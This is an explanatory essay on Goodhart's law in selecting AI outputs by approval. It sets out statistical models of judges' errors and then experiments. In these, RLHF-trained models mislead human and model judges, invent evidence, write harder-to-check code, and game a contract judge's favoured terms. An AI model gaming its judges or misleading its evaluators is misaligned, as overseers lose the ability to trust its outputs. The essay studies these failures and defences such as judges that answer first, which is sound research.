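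A held-out judgement is also easy to use up. If the owner keeps sending the engineer reports until the engineer approves one, that verdict has become part of the selection. The council would then need a judge the owner had never consulted.

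## How quality changes as selection for approval gets stronger

An owner who keeps sending reports until the engineer approves one selects much more strongly for approval than one who sends a single report. The harm this does depends on the judge's errors, above all those on the few highest-scoring outputs.

Let *G* be an output's quality and *X* the judging error, so that its approval is *M* = *G* + *X*. The judge keeps every output whose approval is above a threshold *m*. The question is how raising *m*, which makes the selection stronger, affects the average quality of the kept outputs.

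### The normal model

Suppose that quality and error are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, and measure each from its average. Let *a* be the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive if the judge tends to overrate good outputs and negative if the judge tends to overrate bad ones. Then approval, which is quality plus error, has variance *a* + *b* + 2*c*, and its covariance with quality is *a* + *c*.

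To find the expected quality of an output with approval *m*, split quality into a multiple of approval and a remainder, *G* = *βM* + *R*, and choose *β* so that *R* is uncorrelated with *M*. This requires

$$\text{Cov}(G - \beta M,\, M) = (a + c) - \beta(a + b + 2c) = 0$$

For jointly normal quantities, being uncorrelated implies being independent. Knowing the approval therefore reveals nothing about *R*, which averages zero, and

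$$E[G \mid M = m] = \beta m = m\,\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

For a judge with *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, whose errors are fairly small and unrelated to quality, each extra unit of approval comes with 4/5 = 0.8 extra units of quality on average. An output that scores 5 points above average is about 4 points better than average, and the remaining point is error. Selected outputs are therefore less good than their scores suggest, which is the weak claim.

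If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the judge makes large errors that tend to favour bad outputs. An example is a panel that prefers confident reports when the most confident writers have checked the least. The formula gives (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25, so each extra unit of approval lowers quality by a quarter of a unit.

The relationship is a straight line in both cases, so if selection does harm in this model, it does so from the start, and anybody who compared approval with quality on a random batch of drafts would find a negative correlation. The model can't represent a judge who is useful at first and misleading later, which is what the strong claim describes. The slope can't be negative unless the errors vary more than quality does, because the size of the covariance can't exceed √(*ab*).

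Even the weak claim can fail if the panel is timid. Such a panel may score nearly every report between 5 and 7, marking the best ones down and the worst ones up. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = −1.5, the slope is 1.25, so a high-scoring report is better than its score. The optimizer's curse doesn't apply here because it requires each option's estimate to be right on average, and this panel systematically underrates good reports.

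Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the normal model with any covariance and asked what happens to the correlation between approval and quality among the outputs that survive. As the threshold rises, this correlation shrinks towards zero, roughly as

$$\text{Corr}(G, M \mid M > m) \approx \frac{(a+c)\sqrt{a+b+2c}}{m\sqrt{ab-c^2}}$$

They call the case benign if average quality keeps rising all the same, which it does whenever quality varies more than the errors. For the judge with a slope of 0.8, the exact figures are:

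| Outputs kept | Average approval | Average quality | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 16% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| Top 2.3% | 5.3 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| Top 0.13% | 7.3 | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| Top 0.003% | 9.4 | 7.6 | 0.40 |

A one-point difference in approval predicts the same difference in quality at the top as anywhere else. But the best-scoring outputs bunch just above the threshold, so their scores differ little, while their true quality still varies by nearly a point in either direction. The judge's approval, though very useful for finding these finalists, is therefore much less useful for ranking them, which is a mild form of the middle claim. Somebody who wants to choose among them should look for another judge.

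### When a few errors are enormous

In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. Very large values are more common in many real quantities, such as financial returns. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. If that chance is 1/*x*³, for example, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 97 per cent of the values above 100 are also above 101.

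In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) showed that when errors are independent of quality, the likely cause of a very high score depends on how both are distributed. The cause could be high quality, a large error or some of each. If both are normally distributed, some of each is most likely, because an extreme value of either is so rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality isn't, the most likely cause by far is one huge error on an otherwise ordinary output.

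Their proof needs the error's tail to be well behaved and heavier than quality's by more than a linear factor. In the version that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, published, there has to be some *p* > 1 for which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{t^p\, P(G > t)}{P(X > t)} = 0$$

Then E[*G* | *M* > *m*] approaches E[*G*] as the threshold rises, so the gain in average quality from selection approaches zero. But if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, selecting hard enough can raise average quality to any level.

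An invented example shows how quality changes at intermediate levels of selection. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the probability that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³ for every *x* ≥ 1.

| Approval above | Share of outputs kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

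Keeping the tenth of outputs with the highest approval works well, but keeping only the top thousandth works much worse. The strong claim is true of this judge, even though the judge's errors vary less than quality does and the overall correlation between approval and quality is 0.76.

However, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the 2023 post, proves that if errors are independent of quality, selected outputs are never worse on average than random ones. For any given size of error, an output is kept if its quality is above some cut-off, and the average quality above a cut-off can't be lower than the overall average. Heavy-tailed errors alone can remove all the benefit of searching, but they can't produce Armstrong's marketing worlds, which he expected to be worse than the worlds people would find by searching less hard.

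Thomas and Kwa applied the result to AI-written plans for making AI safe. They modelled the process as drawing documents at random and keeping those that people rate very highly. If the true quality of plans is light-tailed and the raters' errors are heavy-tailed, the chosen plan will be no better than a random document. If quality is heavy-tailed too, the errors must not have much heavier tails. Nobody knows whether the quality of plans is light-tailed or heavy-tailed, so Thomas and Kwa recommend making sure the errors are light-tailed. They connect this to a dispute between John Wentworth on one side and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other about whether evaluating such plans is much easier than writing them. The dispute matters because getting AI to do this research is useful only if people can recognise a good plan.

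### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, and the scores were close to normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random word fragments also looked normal with the other, smaller model, but the result with Starling was ambiguous. They then used an algorithm that searches for high-scoring strings. It raised scores only modestly, and the strings it found were ones a chatbot would almost never write. Heavy-tailed errors should usually have made the scores heavy-tailed too, so they concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed.

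Newer measurements mostly agree. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small language model attempt problems from a mathematics competition and scored 5,000 continuations of each of two partly written answers. The scores were lopsided overall, but the top fifth matched the tail of a normal curve almost perfectly, and nine other examples looked similar. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompt they were trained for, but that rare, very high scores are more plausible on unfamiliar material.

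Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt because it varies, but they mean something different by "heavy" than Thomas and Kwa do. Their scores have a fixed maximum, and a tail is heavy when many outputs score close to that maximum. A heavy tail in this sense is therefore not evidence of the unbounded errors that Thomas and Kwa had in mind.

This is moderately reassuring about reward models on familiar questions. It is little evidence about panels of people, whom none of these studies measured, or about how a judge would score outputs that an ordinary language model hardly ever writes. The samples contained thousands of outputs, but a long training run may reach outputs that an ordinary model would write less than once in a billion tries.

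### When errors depend on quality

Light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are independent of quality. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, found this assumption implausible in a review of the 2023 post. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure that works in familiar conditions can fail in others. A smile on a human-looking face usually means a happy human, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Similarly, an expert will usually judge an ordinary alignment proposal soundly. But if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the manipulation will cause the expert's error, so the error won't behave like random noise.

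Thomas and Kwa had acknowledged the problem themselves. They expected complicated plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate, so large errors and extreme quality would occur together. They noted that dependence between error and quality can also help, since some very good outputs, such as formal proofs, are unusually easy to check.

Selection can do harm when a judge's errors depend on quality, even if the judge isn't biased for or against any level of quality. Kwa and colleagues imagine a judge who scores outputs perfectly unless their quality is within one standard deviation of average. For these middling outputs, the judge's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then all go to lucky middling outputs. As selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected outputs should approach 1,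 because the best middling outputs need the least luck. Kwa and colleagues instead state that it falls back to zero. Even a quality of 1 is a poor result for an unlimited search, since about one random output in six is better.

If the errors are largest for the worst outputs, selecting for approval can produce worse outputs than choosing at random, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs such a case, again with errors that average zero at every level of quality.

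Majka and El-Mhamdi give the most extreme example. Quality is never negative and averages 1. The error is heavy-tailed, and they link it to quality so that very large errors happen mostly to outputs that are almost worthless. Average quality among the selected outputs then falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, following

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

Here *η* is the smallest possible error, and *b*, which earlier stood for a variance, now sets how quickly large errors become rare. With *η* = 1 and *b* = 3, outputs with approval above 20 have an average quality of about 1/400, so picking at random would give results 400 times better. Oddly, making large errors rarer by raising *b* makes quality fall faster, because of how the example ties large errors to low quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome strong, and it goes well beyond the strong claim,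 which requires only that quality declines after some point. They built the example to show what effect dependence can have, not to model any actual judge.

The best evidence about actual judges comes from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), which used mathematics and programming problems with known answers to examine the scores of right and wrong answers separately. Best-of-*n* succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean, so the group with the higher average score tends to win when *n* is small, but as *n* grows, the group whose scores vary more eventually wins, whatever the averages.

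Suppose right answers score 3 points more than wrong ones on average, but have a standard deviation of 1 while wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring how many of the answers are right, the two maximums draw level when

$$3 + \sqrt{2\log n} = 2\sqrt{2\log n}$$

which happens at *n* ≈ 90. Beyond that, best-of-n increasingly picks wrong answers. Every distribution in this example is normal, so a test for heavy tails would find nothing wrong with the judge.

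Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six reward models. In 89 per cent of cases right answers had the higher average score, and in 71 per cent the scores of wrong answers also varied more, which is the condition for an eventual decline. But the decline can require a very large number of answers. If the standard deviations in the example had been 1.9 and 2, reaching the crossing point would have taken far more answers than a computer could generate.

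This may be why more selection still helped on average. With one of the reward models, accuracy over all problems rose from 33 per cent for best-of-32 to 39 per cent for best-of-8,192. On the problems where the team identified a harmful effect of selection, accuracy fell from 16 per cent to 5 per cent. Some fall was inevitable because these problems were picked out for showing harm, but the comparison shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on particular questions falls sharply. A council that knows only that a panel's favourites are usually better than random drafts can't tell whether selection helps or harms on the question of the bridge.

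### One output in a million

A judge can be almost perfect overall and still be dangerous to optimise against. Suppose the quality of a program's drafts is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a judge scores every draft correctly except for the one in a million that contains an exploit, perhaps an odd phrase that confuses a reward model. That draft's true quality is 0, but the judge gives it 12, more than any draft without an exploit gets in practice. The correlation between approval and quality over all drafts is still about 0.9999.

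Best-of-n picks an exploit whenever at least one of the *n* drafts is an exploit, which has probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Drafts | Chance that an exploit wins | Average quality of the winner | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.0 | 15.1 |

The judge and the correlation are the same in every row. The judge is excellent for choosing from a hundred drafts, but someone who uses it to choose from ten million will reliably get the worst one.

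The last column measures how strongly best-of-n selects. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, expresses how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the original one. To calculate it, rank each output by the fraction *u* of all outputs that score below it. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank *u* by *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. The average of log *u* for the winner is −1/*n*, so

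$$KL = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Divergence grows slowly with the number of drafts, because each further unit takes almost three times as many. Going from 100 drafts to 10 million, a 100,000-fold increase, makes the divergence only about four times as large. Training can produce much higher divergence.

The scores in this example never go above 12, so no tail is heavy. Checking the judge on random drafts wouldn't help much either, because a sample of 30,000, as large as the largest that Kwa and colleagues used, would have only a 3 per cent chance of containing an exploit. As with image classifiers, a low error rate on random inputs doesn't show that a judge can withstand a search for inputs that fool it.

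A high correlation can also mislead if it holds only in the training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward as a mixture of what people really find acceptable and some spurious feature. The two may occur together in the examples people rated but not when the system is in use. The paper gives a simple case in which RLHF then lowers the true rate of acceptance, although the reward had looked like a good predictor during training.

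### From rise and fall to a budget

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, called "gold" scores, as true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and selected answers by the proxies' scores.

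The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. They fitted this formula to data for *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. According to the formula, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at best-of-55, for instance, the whole gain would be gone by about best-of-490,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results. Reinforcement learning produced a rise and fall too, with log *d* in place of the *d* inside the brackets.

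That curve is an example of the strong claim, although "quality" here means a score from another model. It also rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy's errors were normal and independent of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton proved a version of the straight-line formula for such errors, and under it the gold score should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason it fell is that errors and quality were dependent. Answers that a proxy badly overrates may have features that lower their gold score. They concede that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models they tested.

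*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline in quality.

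But an imperfect judge doesn't necessarily produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that the effect depends on how the judge's errors relate to whatever the selection favours. Yano and colleagues show that accuracy can also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then recover, depending on whether right or wrong answers have the higher average score and which group's scores vary more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that under fairly mild conditions average quality changes direction at most once. If that holds for a given judge, a developer who has seen quality rise and then fall can't expect harder selection to bring it back up.

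These results make it natural to ask how much selection a given amount of human judgement can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this for a simple model in which the quality of outputs is normal with standard deviation *σ* and people have compared *N* pairs of them. If a prompt makes a fraction *p* of all outputs relevant and the selection has divergence *K*, the average gain in quality is at most

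$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pN)\}}$$

Intuitively, the part that depends on *N* arises because comparing *N* pairs gives information about at most 2*N* outputs, of which about 2*pN* are relevant. No method of using the comparisons can do better than picking the best of these relevant outputs, and the best of *k* normal draws is at most about *σ*√(2 log *k*) above average.

In experiments with a large reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, gains did grow roughly as the square root of log *N*. Where the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain means raising that number to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion if every output is relevant.

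The divergence of best-of-*n* is about log *n*, so the bound also suggests a rough limit on *n*. Once *n* is well above the number of relevant comparisons, more drafts can still raise the score, but the comparisons no longer contain enough information to raise quality with it. A reward model trained on a thousand comparisons of bridge reports might therefore choose sensibly among a few hundred drafts, but if it chooses among a million, the winner's extra score will mostly be error.

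## Experiments on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure how much of a selected output's score is error only if they know the right answer. They therefore study selection for approval on questions such as school arithmetic, where they have an answer key and can hide it from the judge. In the cleanest design, they train two copies of a model the same way except for the reward, which is the judge's approval for one copy and correctness for the other. They then count how many of each copy's answers the judge accepts and how many are right. They need the second copy because a model can fail to improve for other reasons, such as questions that are too hard for it. If only the copy trained on approval becomes more convincing without becoming more correct, the reward is probably the cause.

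### Three minutes to judge an answer

The best-known experiment of this kind with human judges is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The team knew which outputs were right because several people had worked out the answers to the reading questions without a time limit, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

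The team trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on users' preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the team first watched people check code and found that they wrote an average of two or three simple tests per program. It therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the answer key.

Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They weren't told whether an output came from before or after training. They approved of the trained models' outputs more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, although correctness barely changed. The false positive rate rose further:

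| Task and reward | False positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline results are the rises of 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. After training with the first reward model, the evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the reading answers, which is worse than guessing at random. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

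Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but people found the trained models' inventions more convincing. Training also made the programs harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set, but its layout was so clear that people easily found the mistake.

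Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Correctness increased, and the false positive rate rose much less than under ordinary RLHF. The design required this comparison, and the result seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran part of the reading experiment and found that their trained models chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

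They traced this to the training code, which cut each story to about 480 tokens (word fragments), although the average story had about 5,000. When they had GPT-4o, a language model, check the shortened stories, it found too little information to answer the question in about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. So the model usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it and could reward almost nothing except persuasive writing.

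Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

They attribute the original reward hacking, meaning a rise in reward without better work, entirely to the missing text, but their own follow-up doesn't quite support that. In their re-run of the original experiment, accuracy fell during training. When they used the newer model and new prompts but still left out the stories, accuracy didn't fall, so the change of model or prompts must explain part of the difference. Accuracy also stayed close to chance while the reward rose, so approval still increased without a gain in correctness. The model learned to answer the questions only when it was given the full story.

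In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they meant the supervision to be flawed, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. They add that popular training software often cuts inputs short. The first point is a fair defence of a reward model that hasn't seen the story, since hurried judges are common in real life. It is a weaker defence of a writer that hasn't seen it, since developers would normally try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The original paper didn't mention either restriction, and other researchers had cited it as evidence about standard RLHF.

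The critique corrected only one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would have found the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing. In the programming set-up, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues write, though, in the LessWrong version of their post that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how strongly that incentive operates in ordinary training.

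### A model that marks its own arithmetic

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) replaced the human judges with a model and compared its judgments with correctness more carefully. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answered school word problems in a rigid format with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent. The same model then marked the answers without seeing the answer key. Training made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected.

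After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy had barely changed, going from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the key and changed nothing else, acceptance didn't rise faster than accuracy, and accuracy rose by about three points. The reward, not the training method, therefore caused acceptance to rise without a gain in accuracy.

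The judge's approval was weak evidence even at the start. It accepted about 96 per cent of right answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones, so the probability that an accepted answer was right was

$$\frac{0.209 \times 0.964}{0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651} \approx 0.28$$

Acceptance raised the chance of a right answer from about 21 to 28 per cent. After training, the judge accepted nearly 97 per cent of right answers and 91 per cent of wrong ones, which gives

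$$\frac{0.202 \times 0.965}{0.202 \times 0.965 + 0.798 \times 0.906} \approx 0.21$$

Somebody who learned that the judge had accepted an answer would now move from about 20 to 21 per cent. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers come from the mildest of three runs, so the average result was slightly worse. This is a very direct measurement of the middle claim. It doesn't support the strong claim, because the answers didn't become worse.

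The newly accepted mistakes were shorter on average than those the judge had accepted before, and they were neatly laid out, with wrong arithmetic. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rose sharply in three of the five runs and hardly moved in the other two.

Best-of-16 selection had a similar effect without any training. Zhou applied it to a small model's programs for 120 coding problems. Compared with picking a program at random, it raised the share of programs the judge accepted from about 47 to 88 per cent, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 27 to 29 per cent.

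### How large the gap can get

Zhou also worked out how far acceptance can exceed accuracy. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right, *FPR* the false positive rate and *FNR* the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Then

$$\text{accepted} - \text{right} = (1-A)\,FPR - A\,FNR \;\le\; 1 - A$$

The limit is close to a truism, since a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. The interesting question is how close training brings the gap to that limit.

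| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, reasoning off | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Related arithmetic, reasoning on | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

Switching off the model's reasoning was a deliberate handicap, and with reasoning on, most of the gap disappears. A developer could fairly conclude that training a capable model on easy questions does little harm overall. Wrong answers were rarer with reasoning on, but the last column shows that the judge still accepted more than half of them. That matters more to someone assessing a single answer, who couldn't count on the judge to catch an error.

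### A second opinion

Zhou had other models mark the same answers to test whether training had merely taught the model the quirks of one judge. All three accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share rose from 48 to 57 per cent for a judge from the Llama family, which had played no part in the training, from 76 to 92 per cent for Gemma, and from 57 to 77 per cent for a larger Qwen model. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all agreed still passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers after training.

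The rates Zhou reports imply that Llama's overall acceptance rose from about 54 to 58 per cent. A council that used Llama for a held-out judgement would have taken this for a slight improvement.

Training the model on the panel's joint verdict taught it to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. A fourth judge that Zhou had kept out of the training also accepted many more wrong answers than before. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, no voting rule can reject a wrong answer that looks right to all of them.

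Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran an independent test with the same kind of word problem. Here the models could write out their working, and the judges were separate models that didn't change during training. The smaller of the two models that Wang trained started with 33 per cent of its answers right. After 150 steps of training the results depended heavily on the judge:

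| Judge (billions of parameters) | Answers accepted before training | Accepted after | Answers right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 47% | 58% | 33% |

The smallest judge approved practically every answer when 98 per cent of them were wrong. This is a much starker example of the strong claim than the rise and fall that OpenAI measured with reward models. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same model's accuracy barely changed, so the judges caused the falls. Wang's larger model gained about five points when rewarded for correct answers, but with every judge it finished no more accurate than it began.

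Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool. But even the best judge in the table accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. One wrong answer it accepted had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave their total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang's results on second opinions are more encouraging than Zhou's. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge had hardly any extra effect on a Llama judge, while the effect of those that fooled the larger Qwen judges partly carried over. A model that has learned to fool a weak judge may rely on faults that another judge doesn't share. Fooling a stronger judge seems to require mistakes that are harder for anyone to spot, though these experiments are too small to establish that.

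### Judges that answer first

Zhou's judge got 93 per cent of the word problems right when asked to solve them, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. Telling it to work out the answer itself and reject anything doubtful helped only a little, and it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent. Both tests used 128 questions, so that is about one wrong answer accepted.

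The judge could see the model's answer both times, so the improvement didn't come from hiding it. Seeing an answer had apparently drawn the judge's own working towards it. Zhou argues that a judge whose answer doesn't depend on the one it is shown will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. Here the judge's error rate was about 7 per cent and its false positive rate was 71.9 per cent, so it can't have been working independently.

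In another experiment, Zhou hid the model's answers from the judge, had the judge solve each problem itself, and based the training reward on whether the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation but did not improve the model's accuracy at arithmetic.

This defence worked in large part because the experiment handicapped the model. The judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, while the model, answering without its usual reasoning, could solve 20 per cent, so comparing the model's answer with the judge's own was almost as good as checking it against the answer key. On the coding problems, where judges were less reliable solvers, having the judge answer first reduced the gap between acceptance and correctness from 38 to 23 points for a middle-sized judge. For the smallest judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, answering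 first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined this weakness with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs in batches of eight. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8's verdict, and the scores determined which two programs would seed the next batch. After twelve batches, Gozel counted the programs that scored highly but failed a hidden set of tests.

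One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. The winning programs also merged intervals with a gap between them, so that 1–2 and 3–4 became 1–4. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were wrong but scored highly. In its written verdict, the judge described what the faulty line did and gave this as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own program first, the number of wrong programs with high scores fell to zero in both runs.

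The same change made things worse on another task, reading lengths of time written as text. The number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's program accepted badly written times that it should have rejected, so programs with the same fault scored higher for matching it. In one run the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same number as the judge's program.

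Gozel suggests having the judge solve the task a few times beforehand and marking its solutions against tests it hasn't seen, which takes little compute. Opus never solved the time-reading task in three attempts, and it did have trouble judging that task. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and answering first worked perfectly. In the run where Gozel recorded the judge's program, that program happened to be right, so luck may have contributed to the defence's success. A smaller and cheaper judge solved the interval task every time and, without answering first, let through only 4 wrong programs of 96. A judge's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge a particular task.

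Few people seem to use the defence yet. Gozel checked the standard judge settings in eight popular software packages and found 24 where it would have made sense to require the judge to answer first, but none did. Nine of them had the judge reason step by step with the answer already in view, which is close to the instruction that helped Zhou's judge so little. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges and so has an interest in finding fault with them, but anyone can check the settings.

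### Learning the judge's vocabulary

Many outputs can't be checked against a single correct answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which an AI agent reviews contracts, flags faulty clauses and explains the faults. A judge model scored each explanation against a human reviewer's, and another model kept rewriting the agent's instructions to raise the score.

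The judge gave extra credit for certain legal terms. The rewritten instructions soon made the agent begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23 to 80 per cent, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. Wahi's figures come from single runs on test sets of fewer than twenty contract clauses, so the exact size of the increase means little. Still, the search found the judge's bias toward those terms without anyone pointing it out, because adding a paragraph was easier than reviewing contracts well.

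Even a reward for correctness depends on someone's judgment, because a person or a program has to produce the answer key. In another of Wahi's cases, a bug in the software that loaded the human reviewers' decisions marked a contract as acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent had correctly flagged the omission, but the rewriting process then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to make its answers match the key.

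### What the judge can tell and what the model can do

The formula for the gap suggests why these experiments came out so differently. A judge can be fooled only if the model produces wrong answers and the judge accepts them, so eliminating either condition eliminates the harm. Rewarding answers for matching the answer key kept wrong ones from being accepted. In Gozel's two remaining tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first batch, so the judge had no wrong answers to accept.

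Partial improvements are less dependable. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted right answers 31 points more often than wrong ones, so the model had an incentive to be right. But it had little room to improve, since even the answer key added only three points to its accuracy, and it could make wrong answers look better. The reading model was in a similar position when it had only the shortened stories. When it could read the whole story and the reward model could check its argument against the text, approval and accuracy rose together.

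A more controlled test supports the same conclusion. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against flawed judges and found that it exploited their flaws only on hard problems. They had planted the exploits in the model's earlier training, so the result doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

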